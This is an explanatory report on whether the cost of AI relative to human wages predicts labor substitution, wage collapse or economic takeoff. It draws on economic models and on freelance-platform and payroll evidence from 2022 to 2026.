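What happens to pay after a task crosses the line? Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers an economy in which computing can do every kind of work and keeps getting more plentiful. Pay for a given kind of work then can't stay above the cost of the computing that would replace it:

highest sustainable wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to do the same work

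If $5 of computing produces what a person produces in an hour, an employer has no reason to pay that person $60. The person can still earn $5, because their work frees up computing for other uses. Restrepo concludes that people's work would keep some value, but their pay would stop rising with the economy, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of computing.

Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, argued that computers raise wages while they do only the few jobs at which they have a strong advantage, and lower wages once they take over most other jobs.

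Korinek and Suh find that wages can collapse before AI can do everything. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, more people compete for the tasks that only people can do. Eventually there are too many people for those tasks, and some have to do work that machines also do, for the same return a machine earns. In the simulated scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow at first, then collapse before full automation. After that, labor and computing earn equal returns, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

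If the wage falls to the cost of the computing, the ratio of computing cost to wage rises to 1. Suppose an analyst earns $60 an hour and an AI agent does the same work for $0.60, including checking, so the ratio is 0.01. If the agent is a full replacement, either analysts' pay falls by up to 99 percent or employers stop hiring people for the work.

If analysts are still working the same hours for $60 several years later, the AI work that $0.60 buys is probably not equivalent to theirs. The study may have left out review, responsibility for mistakes or knowledge of the client. A ratio that stays at 0.01 while people keep doing the work is therefore evidence against full substitution.

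Restrepo describes two paths to full automation, and neither leaves people doing a task for long while the ratio is far below 1. If computing is scarce, firms automate a task only once the computing costs no more than the worker. The ratio falls to 1 and stays there while people gradually move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and only a better algorithm is missing, the ratio can suddenly drop far below 1, but employment in that task drops at the same time.

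The most obvious exception is slow adjustment. If the ratio has been at 0.01 for only a year, the delays between a change in cost and a change in pay are enough to explain why wages haven't moved, but after ten years they aren't.

A legal minimum wage or income support can also keep pay above the computing cost. Nordhaus considers a case in which unskilled labor and information technology are perfect substitutes. If unskilled workers won't work below a certain wage, their pay stops falling at that wage, but their employment goes to zero. The low ratio would then reflect real substitution, which would show up in hours worked rather than pay.

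The other exception arises when workers can switch to tasks that would take more computing to automate. In Restrepo's model, the ceiling on someone's pay depends on the most computing-intensive task that person can do. Suppose a lawyer earns $200 an hour, and AI can review documents for $2 per hour of human-equivalent work but would need $500 of computing to replace an hour in court. The ratio for document review can stay at 0.01 forever without lowering the lawyer's pay, as long as there is enough court work. If thousands of lawyers move from reviewing documents to arguing cases, pay for court work could fall even though AI would cost more than the lawyers.

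### Pay can rise as a task gets cheaper

A low ratio for part of a job can also raise the pay of the people who keep it. Li and colleagues summarize research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who distinguish between a job's expert and inexpert tasks. Automating the inexpert tasks makes the remaining work more skilled, so pay rises but fewer people qualify for the job. Automating the expert tasks lowers pay but lets more people qualify.

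Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies the distinction to software that takes over routine bookkeeping from accountants. For example, an accountant who spends half the week on bookkeeping and serves 20 clients could serve 40 with the software. If the firm finds no new clients, it needs half as many accountants. Those who stay do only the skilled work and may earn more, so average pay could rise even as half the jobs disappear. If lower fees doubled the number of clients, the firm would keep everyone.

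In both cases, the ratio for bookkeeping would give early warning of a change in the job, but not of a fall in pay.

### Takeoff could raise the ratio

In a takeoff, agents would presumably be in high demand, and the chips they run on could become very expensive. Korinek and Suh note that computing may earn very high returns until enough capacity exists, which may take a long time. In Restrepo's scenario with sudden algorithmic advances, the value of computing can jump repeatedly.

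A rise in the price of computing raises the ratio more when computing is a larger share of the AI's cost. Suppose a long software task has a ratio of 0.4 and the AI's entire cost is computing. If the price of computing triples, the ratio rises to 1.2 and the work goes back to people. In the GDPval calculation, tripling GPT-5's 76-cent computing cost would barely change the cost per accepted result, which is mostly professionals' time.

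A rising ratio could mean that AI progress has stalled, or that AI has become so useful that companies are bidding up its price. Data on the quantity of computing sold would help distinguish the two explanations, because in the second case quantity would rise along with price.

Much of that demand might come from AI research. Restrepo extends the model to science and finds that an economy that starts behind the scientific frontier should give research a larger share of computing at first than later. If AI companies followed the same logic, they would run their best agents on their own research and leave less capacity for office work elsewhere.

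Because so few people do frontier AI research, a takeoff in which AI improves AI could be well under way while most workers' pay stayed the same. The relevant ratio would be an AI company's internal cost of running agents divided by the cost of its researchers. Outsiders see only the price to customers, which includes a profit margin and may apply to a weaker model than the one the company uses internally.

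Low wages can also raise the ratio. Restrepo expects people to keep doing some work that isn't needed for economic growth, perhaps hospitality, crafts or customer support. Machines could do this work, but so many people would be available for it that their wages would be too low to justify using computing power instead. A ratio above 1 in these jobs would result from automation elsewhere.

### Which price and wage tests have economists proposed?

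Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching "singularity," a point after which computing and AI sharply accelerate economic growth. The test closest to the cost ratio tracks the price of capital goods, such as machines, buildings and software, relative to wages. This relative price should fall faster and faster as a singularity approaches, but it fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.5 percent in the 1990s and 0.5 percent from 2000 to 2012.

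Another test was whether real wage growth was speeding up. Real wages grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, 2.0 percent in the 1990s and 1.1 percent from 2000 to 2013. Five of the seven tests were negative. The two positive tests were that capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising. At their current pace, the singularity would be about a century or more away.

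Nordhaus treated accelerating wages as a sign of takeoff, whereas Korinek and Suh predict that wages will collapse. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how machines replace people. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital and labor substitute for each other easily but not perfectly. Capital ends up with nearly all income, but the economy grows so fast that after 80 years wages are rising by 200 percent a year.

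Other work also disagrees about wages. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because a group of workers could always cut themselves off from the AI economy and produce as they used to. Restrepo concedes that this fails if they need land, energy or other scarce inputs that the AI economy also uses. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases its claim on diminishing returns to labor. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a literature review, finds that wages could rise or fall, but that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth and lower labor's share of income.

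| Source | What to watch | Expected in a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster |
| Nordhaus | Growth of real wages | Speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh | Wages | Rise, then collapse near full automation |
| Restrepo | Pay relative to the cost of replacement computing | Settles at or below that cost |
| *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* | Labor's share of income | Falls |

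Labor's share of income is a better thing for an early warning to predict than wages, because most models predict that this share would fall, while their predictions for wages differ. Even if a study showed that the ratio predicted wages perfectly, it wouldn't show that the ratio predicts takeoff.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, which builds on a 2021 version of Nordhaus's tests, includes capital's share of income but not wages or the price of AI. On July 1, 2026, the lab rated six of the tracker's 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of transformation and two as strong evidence. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were both continuing long upward trends. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

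Anyone adding a cost ratio to such a tracker would have to decide which wage to use. A ratio based on current pay moves back toward 1 as substitution drives pay down, while one based on 2025 pay, adjusted for inflation, keeps falling as AI gets cheaper. Publishing both ratios would solve the problem, because dividing the 2025-pay ratio by the current-pay ratio gives current pay as a fraction of its 2025 level. If the 2025-pay ratio were 0.01 and the current-pay ratio 0.02, real pay for that work would have halved.

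## What freelance markets and wage data have shown so far

If the ratio of AI cost to human cost gives early warning of substitution, it should fall below 1 for a type of work before buyers commission less of that work from people, and pay should fall last. This sequence should appear soonest on freelance platforms, because a client can stop commissioning articles from one week to the next. Company payrolls change more slowly but cover far more people.

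### Contracts on Upwork after ChatGPT

Economists first found that freelancers were losing work and income before anyone had compared AI agents with professionals on the same tasks. A 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, described in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, looked at freelancers before and after image generators and ChatGPT launched in 2022. Freelancers in the most exposed occupations won 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*, so their average earnings per contract fell by about 3 percent.

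*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Each freelancer's exposure score is the share of tasks in the matching occupation that a language model alone could speed up by at least half without loss of quality. Translation scored highest at 0.8, compared with 0.2 for accounting and 0.02 for photography.

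After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelancers in the most exposed category fell by 7.0 percent relative to demand in an unexposed category. The gap was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters, which implies about 6 percent in the ten quarters before. The average freelancer's exposure was about a third of a translator's, so the typical loss would be closer to 2 percent.

These percentages probably understate the fall in contracts. More than half of the quarterly counts are zero, so Siddiq and Zhang added one to each count before taking logarithms. A 7 percent fall in the count plus one means a somewhat larger percentage fall in the count itself.

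Their sample also includes only freelancers who won a contract in 2022 and still had a profile in March 2026. It leaves out those who closed their accounts, which may hide some of the losses, and everyone who joined later, who may have won some of the lost contracts. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on another 6.6 million records from a large freelance platform, where many newcomers joined after ChatGPT's release while total contracts and earnings held steady. If a newcomer using AI undercuts an established translator, the work has moved to another person rather than to AI alone.

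### What happened to rates

Siddiq and Zhang also studied how clients choose freelancers. For each quarter, they predicted a freelancer's contracts from the self-description, credentials, Upwork reputation and posted hourly rate on the freelancer's profile. They then divided each prediction among these four kinds of information using Shapley values, which average the difference that one kind makes across every combination of the others.

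After ChatGPT, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8 percent in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. The 7.8 percent fall largely reflects the fall in demand, because the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that the contribution of price rose because clients who expect AI to even out the quality of freelancers' work pay less attention to skill and more to price.

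If so, demand should have shifted toward cheaper freelancers. Over the whole period, the shift was 3.2 percent larger in the most exposed category, a difference that chance could explain. In the last four quarters, it was 7.9 percent larger. But when Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among job categories, about one shuffle in eight produced an effect at least that large.

None of this shows that anyone's rate fell. Siddiq and Zhang saw posted rates only for March 2026, so they couldn't estimate how exposure had changed those rates. They also had the rates clients paid on hourly contracts, which are 39 percent of all contracts, and those look stable. A typical freelancer's rate varied by about $8 an hour over the period, compared with a spread of about $46 between freelancers.

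The average price of a service can fall even if nobody changes their rate. If one translator charges $50 an hour, another charges $30, and each works ten hours, clients pay an average of $40 an hour. If clients move two hours of work from the first translator to the second, the average drops to $38.

Fees can also fall while hourly rates stay the same. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that when clients and workers use the same AI tools, prices are based on the faster time. Suppose a designer who charges $20 an hour used to need five hours for a logo and now needs two. The client may offer $40 instead of $100, which leaves the designer's hourly pay unchanged. But if an agent can make the logo for $4, the ratio of its cost to the designer's fee has risen from 0.04 to 0.10.

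Upwork's Future Workforce Index (2026) reports that freelancers started 90 percent more contracts in generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but earned 13 percent less per contract. Their total earnings would still have risen by about 65 percent. Cheaper AI could explain the lower earnings per contract, but so could more freelancers competing for the work or a shift toward smaller and simpler jobs.

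### Small jobs shrink while AI projects grow

Upwork chief executive Hayden Brown told investors that from late February, faster AI adoption had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less (MarketBeat, *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Brown said this wasn't new, but the pace of automation was "faster than previously seen." Worries about war were slowing larger contracts at the same time.

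Brown called AI "marginally a net headwind," according to Barchart's *Upwork Q1 earnings call highlights*. Barchart's *UPWK Q1 Deep Dive* reports Upwork's estimate that AI automation threatens about 10 percent of spending on its marketplace, a share the company says is shrinking. Upwork wants investors to see it as a place for large, complex projects, so it has an incentive to describe the damage as limited to small ones.

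PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork had fewer clients and less total spending in the second quarter, but record spending per client. In its remarks on the third quarter, Upwork (2026) reported that spending per contract had risen 9 percent in a year. Spending on freelancers with AI skills had risen 55 percent to $112 million, about 12 percent of the total.

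Average spending per contract can rise simply because small contracts disappear. If clients sign ten contracts at $300 and five at $3,000, the average is $1,200. If three of the small contracts disappear, the average rises to $1,425, even though total spending falls by 5 percent.

The loss of small jobs is the opposite of what one would expect from the Remote Labor Index, whose results favored trying agents on expensive projects first. A client who stops paying $50 for a product description is probably writing it with a chatbot in ten minutes, not hiring an agent with a $150 budget. Preparation and review take almost no time because the client can see at once whether the description will do, whereas a client who needs an architectural model may not be able to judge one.

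*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a November study by Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), examines Upwork's larger AI projects. Three of its six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, and both companies would like clients to buy AI and freelance work together. The researchers compared job posts for work involving AI, such as adding a chatbot to an app or fixing AI-generated text, with other posts in the same category and month.

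| | AI-related posts compared with others |
|---|---|
| Fixed-price budget | 52% higher |
| Posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days, hourly contracts | 41% higher |

Clients were buying more hours at almost the same hourly rate. An hourly contract with 41 percent more hours at a 1.5 percent higher rate costs 43 percent more, close to the difference in fixed budgets. Upwork advertises a much larger premium in its index, where freelancers who do AI work earn 34 percent more per hour. That figure probably reflects the kinds of work in which AI is common, since Chin and colleagues found a gap of only 9 percent in posted rates before adjusting for category and month.

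Companies with large budgets may be more likely to ask for AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI made any project bigger. But if the pattern holds, cheaper AI is raising demand for some human work, and a falling cost ratio for drafting text or code wouldn't show that.

### Young workers in company payrolls

The best evidence for ordinary jobs in the United States comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. After November 2022, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations.

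Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks. Young people's employment didn't show the same decline in occupations where people mostly use Claude to assist their own work.

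Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these figures don't prove AI is the cause, and three of their own checks support that caution:

- Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimated loss in the most exposed fifth, from 18 to 9 percentage points. That would be too much adjustment if AI mainly replaces knowledge taught in college.
- Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. The later decline went well beyond a return to normal, however.
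- In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points and could have been zero. The ADP gap over the same period was 13.2 points.

Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work. A 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that accounting for working from home greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and still found that exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. The two teams used different data and defined junior workers differently.

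The Stanford policy institute SIEPR notes that other researchers have also found declines in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so it can't explain any decline before then.

### Pay has moved much less

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined base salaries in ADP's records. After adjusting for inflation, they found little difference in salary growth between more and less exposed occupations, for young workers or older ones.

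Hiring fewer juniors can raise average pay and hide a decline in wages, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, workers of all ages in exposed jobs got somewhat smaller raises. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. These pay differences were all small compared with the gap in employment.

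Base salary excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the pay in some jobs exposed to AI, so employers may have made cuts that don't appear in the data. Employers may also be slow to change salaries, or AI may be taking over skilled tasks in some jobs and routine tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay.

Chin and colleagues cite three other recent studies, one covering 41 countries, in which employers adjusted mostly through jobs and hiring, while the effects on wages were smaller or more varied. The evidence that employment changes before pay is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused the change.

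### Which moved first?

Of the cost series in these studies, only GDPval's cost per accepted result covers several models and includes review. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a ratio of 1.11. Of the models priced, o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, were the first with a ratio below 1.

| Measure | First movement | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts of exposed Upwork freelancers | After ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | 9.6% relative loss, year to March 2026 |
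| Young Americans' employment in exposed jobs | 2023 | 19% gap, June 2026 |
| GDPval cost ratio, one try with review | Below 1 by April 2025 | 0.39 for GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| Hourly rates on Upwork | No clear change | Stable to March 2026 |
| Base pay in exposed American jobs | Little change | Small differences, June 2026 |

Freelancers had been losing contracts for more than two years when the ratio of AI cost to human cost fell below 1, and OpenAI didn't publish the ratio until the autumn of 2025.

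However, GDPval may be the wrong test for the earliest losses, because its average task is worth $361 and the first freelance jobs lost were probably much simpler. Suppose a shop owner pays a freelancer $30 for a product description. If the owner can get a good one from ChatGPT in 15 minutes, and values that time at $40 an hour, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is 0.33. The ratio would have dropped below 1 on the day ChatGPT came out, and demand for freelancers could have fallen within weeks. It might have given a short warning, but nobody was pricing such jobs at the time.

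The more recent figures are no clearer. On Upwork, the relative loss of contracts grew from about 6 percent to 9.6 percent after April 2025, as the GDPval ratio was falling. But in the payroll data, the gap for young workers took 32 months to reach 15 percent in July 2025, then grew by 4 points in the next 11 months. That is slightly slower than before, while GDPval's ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.39. Employers may not have responded yet, or they may have cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve.

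If remote work or a weak job market caused most of the hiring gap, there is no connection between the two to time.

### Has demand fallen most where AI succeeds most?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but Chin and colleagues come closest. For 63 categories of freelance work, they compared each category's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 with its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, then looked at how its Upwork share had changed. The results fit substitution in 43 categories, which either had a larger share on ChatGPT than on Upwork and lost Upwork share, or had a smaller share on ChatGPT and gained it. About 32 would have fit if each category had a 50% chance of doing so.

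The decline is clearest in content writing, where job posts fell more than twice as fast as on Upwork overall. Video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace.

But people can use ChatGPT for a task without getting good results, and the sample covers only individual consumer accounts. Web development made up less than half a percent of the conversations, yet its share of Upwork's posts fell by about 2 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, more than any other category's. Many clients may have been building websites with coding agents, which the comparison doesn't count. Mobile development was even rarer on ChatGPT, and its share of posts grew the most.

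Siddiq and Zhang's exposure scores have a similar weakness. Logo design and audio production score zero, though logos and sound effects were among the jobs that agents did best in the Remote Labor Index. Software development scores only 0.05. If AI took contracts in these categories too, Siddiq and Zhang counted some affected freelancers as nearly unaffected, and the true effect would be larger than 7 percent.

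The Remote Labor Index can't settle the question because it leaves out the work that seems to have declined most. Citing an analysis of 2.2 million Upwork posts, the Financial Express reports that writing posts fell by 32 percent in 2025, the largest drop of any category. The index excluded writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Both facts are consistent with substitution, but a proper test would have agents attempt a sample of real jobs in every Upwork category, record the acceptance rate and cost for each category, and compare them with later changes in posts and fees.
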